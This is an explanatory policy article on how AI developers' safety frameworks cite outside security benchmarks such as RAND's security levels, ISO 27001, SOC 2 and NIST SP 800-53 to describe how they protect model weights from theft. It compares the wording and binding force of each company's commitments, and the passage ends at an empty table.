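# Citing outside security benchmarks in AI developers' safety frameworks

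## Model-weight security and the outside benchmarks that frameworks cite

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from those models. In nearly all of these frameworks, the company promises to protect its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. A company cannot safely publish every detail of its defences, so many developers describe them by citing an outside benchmark. The benchmark may be a security level from the American research organisation RAND, the international standard ISO 27001, an accountant's SOC 2 report, or SP 800-53, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These four are very different kinds of document, and how much an outsider can learn from the citation depends on which kind is cited.

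### What a thief gets, and what a framework promises

A leading model's weights take up terabytes of storage and contain almost everything the developer paid for. RAND (2024) gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids that expense and needs only computing power to run the model and its architecture, meaning its layout before training. RAND estimated that the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and a thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

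As long as the weights stay on the developer's own servers, the developer can filter requests, log conversations, close accounts and withdraw the model. If someone steals the weights, the developer loses these controls over the stolen copy and cannot take it back. NTIA, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, has noted that when weights are released openly, people who run the model on their own machines are harder to monitor than people who use the developer's service. The same is true of stolen weights. A stolen model keeps its trained habit of refusing dangerous requests, but a thief can wear that habit away with further training. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from RAND, describes a stolen weight file as "immediate, deployable capability". Such leaks have already happened. RAND cited press reports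 on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024, and considered at least one of these a permanent leak of a model that then ranked among the best.

Developers usually tie their security commitments to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. The company identifies a danger, describes the ability that would make it real, tests its models for that ability, and strengthens its protections when a model reaches that level. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI then requires robust safeguards before deployment and "appropriate security controls" while the model is still in development. Developers link security to capability because a more dangerous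 model does more harm if stolen and attracts more skilled thieves.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve policies that developers had published by December 2025. All but that of the Korean company Naver covered weight security, nine included capability thresholds, and eight contained conditions for halting development. In California these policies are no longer purely voluntary, because Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

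A word like "appropriate" could mean almost anything on its own. A developer can make it specific by listing the controls or by citing an outside document that lists them. A control is a single safeguard or procedure, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights.

### Incorporation by reference

The second method, which lawyers call incorporation by reference, is to adopt content from another document by citing it instead of writing it out. For example, an amateur football league does not explain offside in its handbook. It adopts all of the International Football Association Board's Laws of the Game by including a line that matches follow them.

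The handbook's wording determines whether the league's rule changes when the Laws do. If the handbook names the 2024/25 edition, it makes a fixed reference to that text, under which a goalkeeper who holds the ball for more than six seconds gives away an indirect free kick. If it cites "the current Laws", it makes a moving reference, which follows whatever the cited document later says. In the 2025/26 edition the Board changed the limit to eight seconds and the penalty to a corner kick, so under a moving reference the league's rule changed too, without a vote by the league.

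A fixed reference shows readers exactly what the developer adopted, but it may go out of date. A moving reference stays current, but an outsider controls the text and may tighten it, loosen it or stop publishing it. If a citation gives no date or edition, readers have to guess which kind it is.

RAND's own benchmark refers to both fixed and unfinished outside standards. At several levels it calls for "zero trust" architecture, in which no user or device gets access just for being inside the company's network. For the details it cites a fixed document, version 2.0 of a maturity model that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued in April 2023. At SL3 it also calls for "future implementation" of the top level of CMMC 2.0, a US Defense Department certification scheme for contractors. The department was still writing those requirements, so readers of the list in 2024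 could not know what that item would contain. A developer that adopts RAND's lists also adopts these references.

Labels can also change. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's scheme from weights to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how behind a model. They renamed the original weight levels WSL1 to WSL5 and called the new insight levels ISL1 to ISL5. Their report keeps the 2024 definitions of attackers and levels, so "RAND SL3" in an older framework still refers to the same goal. But "SL" alone can now refer to either scale, and a company may reasonably be at different levels on each. The report gives the example of a developer that pursues level 4 for its weights and stays at level 2 for its insights.

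### RAND's attackers, attacks and levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* is based on interviews with 32 experts and a review of written sources. Fourteen of the experts were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were national security officials, security specialists from industry, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. People from the industry that now cites the benchmark therefore contributed considerably to it, which probably made it more practical and may also have made it more comfortable for AI companies.

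RAND designed its security levels with safety frameworks in mind. It observed that developers often defined their risk levels by the attackers a model should withstand, without yet having concrete plans for the security measures, and it offered its own levels as a "rough blueprint". These levels address only the copying of weights. They are not meant to protect source code or training data, stop tampering with a model, or prevent misuse through the developer's ordinary service.

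RAND's scheme first sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation. It then matches each class to a security level, SL1 to SL5, and defines each level by its "level goal", which is the attackers that a system at that level should stop.

| Attacker class | Team and time | Budget for the operation | Starting position | Level goal |
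|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | SL1: can likely thwart them |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2: can likely thwart most of them |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; the insider has significant access | SL3: can likely thwart them |
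| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | SL4: can likely thwart most of them |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of them |

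The class names are only illustrations, and RAND gives priority to the definition where a name and a definition disagree. The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold from OC3 to OC4, and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. These budgets leave out what an attacker already owns. A state that has spent years building tools can reuse them at little extra cost, so its OC4 operation with a $10 million budget can draw on resources worth far more than that. RAND estimated that the leading cyber nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but even the most advanced states mount only a handful of OC5 operations.

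None of the security levels guarantees protection. Under the stated goals, a system at SL4 should "likely" stop "most" standard state operations. The goal for SL5, which RAND judged out of reach in 2024, uses even weaker wording.

RAND then asked how each kind of attacker might get at the weights. It identified 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories.

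| Category | Number of vectors | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a "zero-day", a flaw that the software's maker has not yet found or fixed |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a backdoor in an authentication product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a second, less secure copy of the weights |
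| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reading the signals that hardware gives off |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Corrupting outside code that the company builds into its own |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing an employee |

RAND listed an attack vector if it found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that are not public. Most of the 38 vectors have already succeeded against real targets. They are also largely independent ways to steal the same weights, so strength against one does not make up for weakness against another, and a company with excellent network security can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer.

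RAND then summarized expert opinion as a score from 1 to 5 for each vector and class of attacker. Each point covers a band of 20 percentage points in the chance that a single operation succeeds. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. Getting an agent hired as an employee scores 1 for OC1 through OC3, 3 for OC4, and 5 for OC5. RAND counted eight vectors that are likely infeasible for the first three classes but feasible for one or both of the top two, though its table of scores shows nine.

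RAND used the scores to sort its protections. Its rule was to put a measure against a given attack in the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 on that attack. Bribery first scores above 1 at OC3, so a programme against insider threats appears at SL3. Pressure through an organisation's investors, or other people with leverage over it, first scores above 1 at OC4, so the vetting of investors appears at SL4.

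This sorting produces the level measures, five cumulative lists of concrete protections. SL1 covers ordinary good practice, including multifactor authentication, encryption, and software updates within two weeks. SL2 requires that the weights be stored only on servers, not laptops, and that an accredited outside firm test the system. SL4 adds hardware-enforced limits on output. SL5 requires that the weights, except those in production use, be kept on a network with no connection to the outside world. The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

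Each security level's goal is defined by a class of attacker, but the list of measures for meeting that goal is an estimate. The scores assume a victim with roughly SL1 defences, those of an average technology company, so they show which attacks a developer should worry about but not how an attacker would fare against a company that had taken every SL3 measure. RAND relied on rounds of expert consultation to judge that. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

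Even so, the scale has become a common way to describe security. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times story in which two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3.

### From attacker to measures at SL3

SL3 is the level at which the scheme first covers insiders: employees, contractors or other people with legitimate access who steal weights or help to steal them. RAND put insiders in OC3 together with professional criminal groups because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. The defences overlap only in part, and the SL3 list contains both sets.

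The attacker class determines SL3's goal, which is a system that can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats. To choose measures that meet this goal, RAND assumed that the attacker already has some access or ability that the defender did not expect. SL2 does not account for insiders and relies largely on encryption and strong logins, which offer little protection against a thief with a valid login. SL3 therefore focuses on making the weights hard to copy, even for the people who work with them every day.

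Under RAND's SL3 list, authorised staff may access the weights only through one of three kinds of interface. The company can restrict people to functions that its security team has reviewed, such as sending text in and getting text out. It can let researchers run any code on a secure machine that tightly limits how fast data can leave. Or it can give them free access inside an isolated room that no electronic device enters or leaves. Many existing tools for debugging and for studying how models work fit none of the three, so SL3 would make a research team's work less convenient.

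RAND suggests limiting output to 1 gigabyte per researcher per month. At that rate, one person would need about 83 years to extract a 1-terabyte model. But a compressed model still performs decently and part of a model may be useful by itself, so RAND advises developers to treat the effective size as at least ten times smaller. One researcher would then need about eight years, and a hundred acting together would need a month. The output limit therefore gives much less protection without a limit on headcount. Under the SL3 list, at most 100 people may use this kind of interface, 50 may use the isolated room, and 20 may make copies.

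Around this core the list has dozens of other measures. Among them:

- At least two people approve every change to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, approve any full copy of the weights.
- No outside service has access to the weights.
- The company checks the background of all employees and screens those with access to weights or sensitive systems every six months.
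- Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints stand between any public space and the machines.
- Staff install critical security updates within two days on personal devices and within seven on production systems.
- An elite outside team, with the company's code and a set of employee credentials in hand, tries to break in.
- The security team numbers at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's headcount, whichever is larger.
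- The company implements NIST SP 800-171, the US rules for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information, "or equivalent".

An auditor could quickly check some of the measures on RAND's list. Others depend on opinion, such as whether an outside team is "elite" or which standard counts as equivalent. The list also includes decoy copies of the weights, meant to trigger an alarm when someone accesses them, although RAND notes that many experts think such decoys do not work. RAND warns that its lists are not a compliance regime, and it meant security teams to adapt them. A developer that writes "SL3" in its framework may therefore be promising the goal, the measures, or some mixture of the two, and only further wording can make clear which.

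### ISO 27001, SOC 2 and NIST SP 800-53

Of the four benchmarks, only RAND's was written for model weights. ISO 27001 and SP 800-53 first appeared in 2005 and SOC 2 around 2010, years before anybody worried about the theft of a frontier model, and all three apply to almost any kind of organisation. In explaining its own design, RAND observed that general security frameworks have moved away from preset levels and towards letting each organisation define its requirements. This gives organisations flexibility, but they can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what good security requires. RAND considered this reasonable where a company risks only its own money and a problem where the public shares the risk.

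ISO 27001 sets requirements for managing security. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish it jointly, and the current edition dates from 2022. An organisation that follows it sets up an "information security management system", which involves deciding which parts of the business to cover, assessing the risks there, choosing controls, assigning responsibility, and reviewing the results regularly. An annex lists 93 reference controls, and the organisation has to justify leaving any of them out. Independent bodies certify organisations that meet the requirements. Certified organisations follow a common process but can reach very different decisions. The standard has no equivalent of RAND's attacker classes, so one certified company may have planned for careless employees and another for a foreign intelligence service.

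SOC 2 is a type of report in which an independent accountant examines a service provider's controls and gives an opinion on them, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The criteria are broad. One, for example, concerns restricting access to protected information. The company designs its own controls to meet the criteria and writes its own description of the system being examined. The main readers are business customers who want to know whether they can trust a supplier with their data. Model weights belong to the supplier rather than its customers, so a SOC 2 report is relevant to weight theft only to the extent that the company has included the systems that hold the weights in the examination.

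Revision 5 of NIST SP 800-53, from September 2020, is a catalogue of more than a thousand security controls and enhancements in 20 families, from access control to supply chain risk. NIST wrote it mainly for US federal agencies, though any organisation may use it, and no one is expected to implement all of it. Users start from a baseline for low, moderate or high impact, then tailor it by adding and removing controls and filling in blanks. An overlay is a ready-made selection and adaptation of controls for one kind of system or threat. One entry is dual authorisation, the same two-person rule that RAND has at SL3, but users must specify which actions need two people, and none of the three baselines includes it. A company could therefore adopt the high baseline in full and still let one engineer copy the model weights alone.

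AI developers also draw on the SP 800-53 catalogue indirectly when they cite RAND. At SL3, RAND lists SP 800-171, which NIST derived from the moderate baseline of SP 800-53. At SL4, RAND calls for compliance with FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest general standard for cloud services, which consists of several hundred controls from the same catalogue.

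## What the frameworks say when they cite a benchmark

Whether citing a benchmark commits a developer to anything depends on the wording around the citation. Developers cite benchmarks in four ways: to set a level their security must reach, to recommend a level, to claim that their security is aligned with a standard, or to point to a certificate they hold. Most citations in current frameworks only recommend a level or claim alignment. Some developers, including Meta, describe how they secure model weights without citing any outside benchmark.

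### Required levels and measures

A framework can easily require a specific level of security. METR's draft template framework, which developers can adapt, calls for security "meeting at least RAND SL3 security goals" and for more where a model is riskier. A developer that adopted this clause would violate its own framework if it went ahead with weaker security. The 2026 frameworks of Google, Anthropic and Meta have no such clause, and neither do the weight-security passages that METR collected from company policies in December 2025.

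Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, comes closest. In the policy that METR quotes, Magic writes that it "will implement" measures "based on recommendations in" RAND's report once its models prove proficient in one of the dangerous capabilities the policy covers. This is a firm promise triggered by a capability threshold, but Magic doesn't name a security level. Its two listed measures, hardening the security of weights and code and restricting access inside the company, are each broad enough to cover dozens of items on RAND's lists. Magic says it aims to make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". On RAND's scale, the first aim corresponds to about SL3 and the second to at least SL4, but Magic sets no date for the second.

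Magic also doesn't make clear which edition of the RAND report it adopted. It gives no date and calls the report "Securing Artificial Intelligence Model Weights", the title of an interim paper RAND published in October 2023. The final report, published in May 2024, is called *Securing AI Model Weights*.

### Google's recommended levels

Google uses RAND's scale more fully than any other company in METR's collection. In version 3.1 of its framework, published on 17 April 2026, it recommends a security level for each of five capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. The table compares these recommendations with the levels METR recorded for version 3.0, from September 2025.

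| Google's threshold | What the model can do | Level in 3.0 | Level in 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Help attackers with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | SL2 | 2+ |
| Cyber | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add severe expected harm | SL2 | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | SL2 | 2+ |
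| Acceleration of AI research | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, in actual use | SL3 | SL3 |
| Automation of AI research | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at similar cost | SL4, for the whole field | SL4, for the whole field |

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) justifies each level by weighing the harm from theft against the downsides of preventing it. On weapons, Google argues that the people who would gain most from the model have few resources and are unlikely to mount a theft of OC3 strength. This assumes that the thief and the user are the same, but a capable criminal group could steal the weights and sell them to people who could not steal them themselves.

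On cyberattacks, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want the model. But it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage, so it concludes that higher security is probably not worth the harm to innovation. It makes a similar argument about manipulation, where harm spreads more slowly and society has time to respond.

Google recommends higher security levels for models that can do AI research, because a thief could use such a model to build more powerful ones. It recommends only SL3 for models that accelerate this research, since it expects the speed-up to come from models combined with a company's working methods, not from the weights alone. It recommends SL4 for models that could fully automate the research, and accepts "substantial innovation costs" at that level.

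Google uses the verb "recommend" throughout and describes each level as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply", so it is advising the whole industry, including itself. For SL4, it adds that the whole field must adopt the level. Google may adjust the levels as its view of the risks changes, and a fallback clause lets it proceed without the recommended level if it judges its security adequate on other grounds. Version 3.1 also introduced a lower tier of thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for which Google recommends no security level.

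Google is more exact about what the levels mean. In a footnote, it defines "security level N" as controls "generally aligned with RAND SL N" and links to RAND's 2024 report, with page numbers. It limits the reference to RAND's goals and excludes the measures. "Generally aligned" leaves some latitude, but the reference is to the 2024 report, so RAND's relabelling of its levels in July 2026 does not change what Google adopted.

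Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, has the same footnote, word for word. In version 1, from May 2024, Google graded security on its own scale from 0 to 4. RAND's final report came out about two weeks later, and Google tied its thresholds to RAND's levels in version 2, from February 2025.

In version 3.1 of its framework, Google replaced SL2 with "2+" for the three misuse thresholds. This is Google's own level, which adds further measures to SL2 and does not appear in RAND's report. Google's security measures were meant to stop the theft of weights in version 3.0, and in version 3.1 they are also meant to stop unauthorised modification. RAND designed its levels only against copying, so Google now uses the scale for a purpose that RAND left out. In its section on AI research and misalignment, Google also acknowledges that RAND's scheme was not designed for that case,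 but uses it as "the most useful reference in this area".

### Anthropic's change from a required standard to a recommendation

Anthropic used to cite RAND inside a binding standard. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, required models above certain thresholds to meet the "ASL-3 Security Standard" (ASL stands for AI Safety Level). If Anthropic could not show that it met the standard, it had to restrict deployment and further scaling. Anthropic defined the standard's aim itself, as being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It also wrote its own list of attackers, which ranged from hacktivists to corporate spies and excluded sophisticated insiders and states that target Anthropic specifically.

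Outside benchmarks came in under one of the criteria for meeting the standard. Anthropic listed "Aligning where appropriate with existing guidance on securing model weights" and named eight sources:

- RAND's 2024 report
- *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, joint advice from seven security agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand
- ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI systems
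- the AI Safety Initiative of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body
- the Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group
- NIST's Secure Software Development Framework
- SOC 2
- NIST 800-53

These sources differ too much to form a single requirement. Two are programmes rather than documents, so they have no single text to align with. Anthropic cited RAND's report by title and year but did not choose a security level from it. It did not specify a revision of NIST 800-53, although its link leads to Revision 5, and its link for SOC 2 leads to a Wikipedia article. The phrase "where appropriate" let the company decide which parts of any source applied. The most specific expectation in the standard, that 5 to 10 percent of employees would do security or closely related work, was written out by Anthropic itself. RAND's SL3 list has a similar figure of 5 percent.

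ISO 27001 is missing from the eight, but Anthropic cited it elsewhere. In October 2024, it published what it called a non-binding description of its planned ASL-3 safeguards on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). One item is an Executive Risk Council to oversee the security programmes under "a risk-based approach aligned with ISO 27001 standard". Citing ISO 27001 makes sense here because it is a management standard, but the citation doesn't explain how Anthropic would protect the weights. A separate item lists concrete controls for that, such as approval by several people and temporary access only, but cites no outside benchmark.

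Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, as the latest. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) the company separates its own plans from its "ambitious industry-wide recommendations", and RAND's scale appears only among the recommendations. The phrase "security roughly in line with RAND SL4" occurs there twice:

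- For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that theft would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It expects that this "would likely mean" SL4.
- For models that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, it recommends a similar argument that covers even attackers backed by leading states, and again expects SL4.

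Both passages qualify the level, which is "roughly" SL4, only "likely", and dependent on the strength of the attackers who remain outside a credible safety regime. Anthropic gives no title, year or page for RAND's scale. Like Google, it applies the level to modifying models as well as stealing them. For a lower threshold, which covers models that help people with basic training make known weapons, Anthropic recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft" but doesn't specify a RAND level.

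Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to these recommendations. It argues that if one developer paused alone, rivals with weaker protections would set the pace. For the first of the two SL4 thresholds, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For the second, it plans ambitious research projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers. It has also stopped defining future safeguards by listing controls, an approach it now considers "overly rigid".

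The change is clearest for models that dramatically speed up AI research. In May 2025 Anthropic required at least an "ASL-4 Security Standard" for such models, to protect the weights from states, but it had not yet written that standard. In July 2026 it named a security level defined in RAND's report, but no longer required anyone to reach that level.

SL4 still has some indirect effect on Anthropic's commitments. Anthropic promises to require a strong argument for safety "along the lines of" its recommendations if it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold. In that case, it would delay development and deployment as needed for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It must also publish a risk report every three to six months, in which it discusses whether it has crossed the thresholds and, where relevant, whether it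 believes it meets the matching recommendations. Readers can therefore expect Anthropic's own view of how its security compares with the recommendation, though the company has not promised to follow it.

### Alignment and certificates at OpenAI and Amazon

METR quotes passages from version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In them, OpenAI requires six groups of security practices for models at the "High" threshold, including access management and defence in depth, and describes its approach as a mix of "industry best practices" and its own innovations. Those passages name no outside benchmark. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

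The newer document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dates from 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) presented it as an account of how the company's practices align with legal requirements in California and the European Union, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's approach to risk as "informed by" standards including ISO 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Both standards cover AI risk management in general, and neither grades the protection of weights. "Informed by" is also the loosest qualifier in any of these citations, because a company can be informed by a standard and still reject most of it.

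Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's controls align with ISO 27001, 27017, 27018 and 27701 and with SOC 2 Type II evaluations. ISO 27017 adds guidance for cloud services, while 27018 and 27701 concern personal data and have little to do with stolen weights. A Type II evaluation is stronger evidence than a Type I report because the accountant tests whether controls worked over a period of months, not just on one day. The measures Blockport then lists, including encryption of the weights and approval by several people, are more informative about theft than the names of the standards.

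In the framework that METR quoted in December 2025, Amazon cites a certificate, writing that it encrypts model data with keys held in a "FIPS 140-2 Level 3 certified" service. FIPS 140-2 is a US government standard for encryption hardware and software, and its Level 3 is unrelated to RAND's SL3. This citation is the easiest to check, because it names an edition, a level and a product. It is also the narrowest, because the certificate is about protecting encryption keys, and an employee who already has permission to use the decrypted weights does not need to break into the key store. The edition is also old, since NIST issued its successor, FIPS 140-3, in 2019. Amazon describes the service as existing practice and does not promise to keep the certificate.

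### Security in the developers' own words

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2 of 7 April 2026, cites no outside benchmark for weight security. At its "High" risk threshold, Meta promises "heightened access controls to model weights" and protections against tampering and theft. At the "Critical" threshold, it promises to prevent tampering and theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". It also refers to "a baseline of controls" for the weights without listing them. Meta does use outside benchmarks for the behaviour of its models. For example, it says it would accept a score of at least 40 percent on MASK, a public test of honesty. It gives no comparable score for its security, though it says it will include an overview of its approach in the reports it publishes with new models.

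For the remaining companies, the evidence is the passages METR quoted in December 2025, none of which cites an outside benchmark for weight security. Some still resemble RAND's scale. Microsoft promises that high-risk models will have security "protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats", which is very close to RAND's goal for SL3. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic described its lower ASL-2 standard as able to "likely thwart most opportunistic attackers", much like RAND's goal for SL2. A reader who knows the scale can guess the level, but the similar wording does not mean that Microsoft has adopted RAND's figures for the attacker's team, time and budget.

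G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, numbers its security levels from 1 to 4, and they are easy to confuse with RAND's. G42's level 2 should make theft "highly unlikely" even for state-sponsored groups, while RAND's SL2 is meant to protect only against opportunistic professionals. A reader who equated the two would badly underestimate what G42 has promised.

The other frameworks are more general. xAI writes that it has "appropriate information security standards" sufficient to stop "a motivated non-state actor", but does not name the standards. NVIDIA promises to give access only to essential staff and to follow "rigorous security protocols". Cohere lists its own core controls, such as multifactor authentication and penetration testing. METR found no commitment on weight security from Naver.

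### The citations compared

The table gives the wording, edition and force of each citation. It includes Anthropic's two older texts to show how the company's wording changed.

| Developer and text | Benchmark | Citing words | Edition cited | Does the wording bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | RAND SL2 to SL4 | "generally aligned with RAND SL N" | 2024 report, with pages | No. Google recommends the levels and has a fallback clause |
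| Anthropic, ASL-3 plans, October 2024 | ISO 27001 | "aligned with ISO 27001 standard" | None | No. Anthropic called the plans non-binding |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | RAND, SOC 2, NIST 800-53 and five others | "Aligning where appropriate with existing guidance" | Year for RAND only | Partly. The standard was binding, but Anthropic chose what to align with |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | RAND SL4 | "roughly in line with RAND SL4" | None | No. It is a recommendation to the industry |
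| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | ISO 42001, NIST AI Risk Management Framework | "informed by" | None | No |
| The same framework, as Blockport describes it | ISO 27001, 27017, 27018 and 27701; SOC 2 Type II | Controls "align with" them (Blockport's wording) | None | Blockport reports alignment, not a promise to maintain it |
| Amazon, as METR quotes it, December 2025 | FIPS 140-2 Level 3 | "FIPS 140-2 Level 3 certified" | FIPS 140-2 | No. It describes current practice |
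| Magic, as METR quotes it, December 2025 | RAND's report, no level | "based on recommendations in RAND's" report | Title without a date | Yes, once a model reaches a threshold |
| Meta, version 2, April 2026 | None | None | None | Meta's promises stand in its own words |
| Microsoft, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere and G42, as METR quotes them, December 2025 | None in the quoted passages | None | None | The promises stand in the companies' own words |
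| Naver, December 2025 | None | None | None | METR found no commitment on weight security |

In California, the force of a citation also depends on which document contains it. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks and to describe in them how they incorporate national and international standards. This gives companies a legal reason to mention standards, but not to adopt any particular one. OpenAI cites ISO 42001 and NIST in the document it wrote with such laws in mind. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses the bill's requirements in separate compliance frameworks, so its statements about SL4 are outside the text it wrote to satisfy the law. A developer that only recommends SL4 in a compliance framework can still comply fully without reaching it.

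## The case that a shared benchmark makes a promise more precise

Most citations in current frameworks are not binding, but they may still make a developer's aim clearer. A company that promises "appropriate" or "adequate" security decides later what those words mean. RAND SL3 is defined in a document that someone else wrote, so critics can hold a company that promises it to that definition.

RAND accepted that companies must develop their own security plans and cannot responsibly share every detail. But it argued that when the public shares the risk, "an idiosyncratic view of one security team" can do harm far beyond the company. Companies and policymakers therefore need a common understanding of how much security a given set of measures provides, and RAND offered its levels for this purpose. Before RAND's final report came out, *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) suggested that AI companies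 use the levels when writing their safety policies.

Other support is less direct. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) treats imprecise commitments as a failure of transparency, because readers can disagree about what the developer promised. It recommends precise language but does not call for outside benchmarks. It also advises developers to avoid jargon, and "RAND SL3" is jargon to anyone who has not read RAND's report. California's Senate Bill 53 only partly supports the view, because it leaves the choice of standards to developers.

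### A meaning the developer cannot quietly rewrite

A company that invents its own security levels can loosen a definition and keep the label, and readers who know only the label will not notice. Google could have done this with its own 2024 scale. It now cites RAND, whose definitions it cannot change, though it can still choose a lower level, add a qualifier or drop the citation.

This protection depends on how well the citation identifies the outside text. US federal agencies face the same problem when they write regulations, since a regulation may oblige a business to follow a technical standard that a private body wrote. Agencies publish their rules in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. By law, an outside text counts as published there if it is "reasonably available" to the people it affects and the Register's director approves the reference. The Code of Federal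 Regulations' *Incorporation by Reference* (2018) sets out the main conditions:

- The reference covers only the edition that the director approved. Later revisions do not count, so every reference is a fixed one.
- The agency must give the text's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number.
- The people affected must be able to obtain and use the text. The agency summarises it, files a copy with the Office of the Federal Register and explains where readers can get one.
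- The agency must make clear that the text is a requirement.
- To change the text it refers to, the agency must publish a notice and amend the regulation.

The wording rules were still in force in August 2026, according to *What is the proper language of incorporation?* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations. The availability condition is less exact than the others. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2014) addressed a petition to define "reasonably available". The amended rules do not define the term, but they require agencies to explain how they made each text available.

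The federal rules also presume that an agency's own publications are unsuitable for incorporation by reference, probably because the agency could print them in the Federal Register. Developers often cite their own publications, the practice this rule discourages. Google bases its protections on its own Secure AI Framework in the same section where it cites RAND, and it can rewrite that framework at any time.

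These rules don't bind AI companies, but they are a good test of Google's footnote on RAND, which is more detailed than most citations in safety frameworks. The footnote's link includes the report's number, RRA2849-1, but the footnote omits the title, date and edition. RAND revised the report in June 2024, a month after publishing it, to add acknowledgments, correct the formatting and expand an appendix. Those changes did not affect the definitions of the levels. If a later revision changed them, readers would not know which version Google meant.

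The footnote easily meets the availability condition, because anyone can read the report on RAND's website. A citation of ISO 27001 would meet it less well, because ISO charges for its standards. Google's citation would not meet the condition that the text be a requirement, because Google only recommends the levels.

A developer could fix all of this with two sentences: "We will meet the goal that RAND sets for Security Level 3 in *Securing AI Model Weights*, report RRA2849-1, as of its June 2024 revision. The report is free to read on RAND's website." The developer would have to amend its framework to adopt a newer edition. Under the federal rules that is an advantage, because the change happens in public.

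### A common scale for comparing companies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) provides some evidence on whether citations help readers compare companies. It graded twelve companies' frameworks on many criteria, including how clearly each company defines the security it needs at a given level of risk. The grades below apply to the frameworks' wording, not the companies' actual security.

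| Company | What the company wrote | Criterion | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
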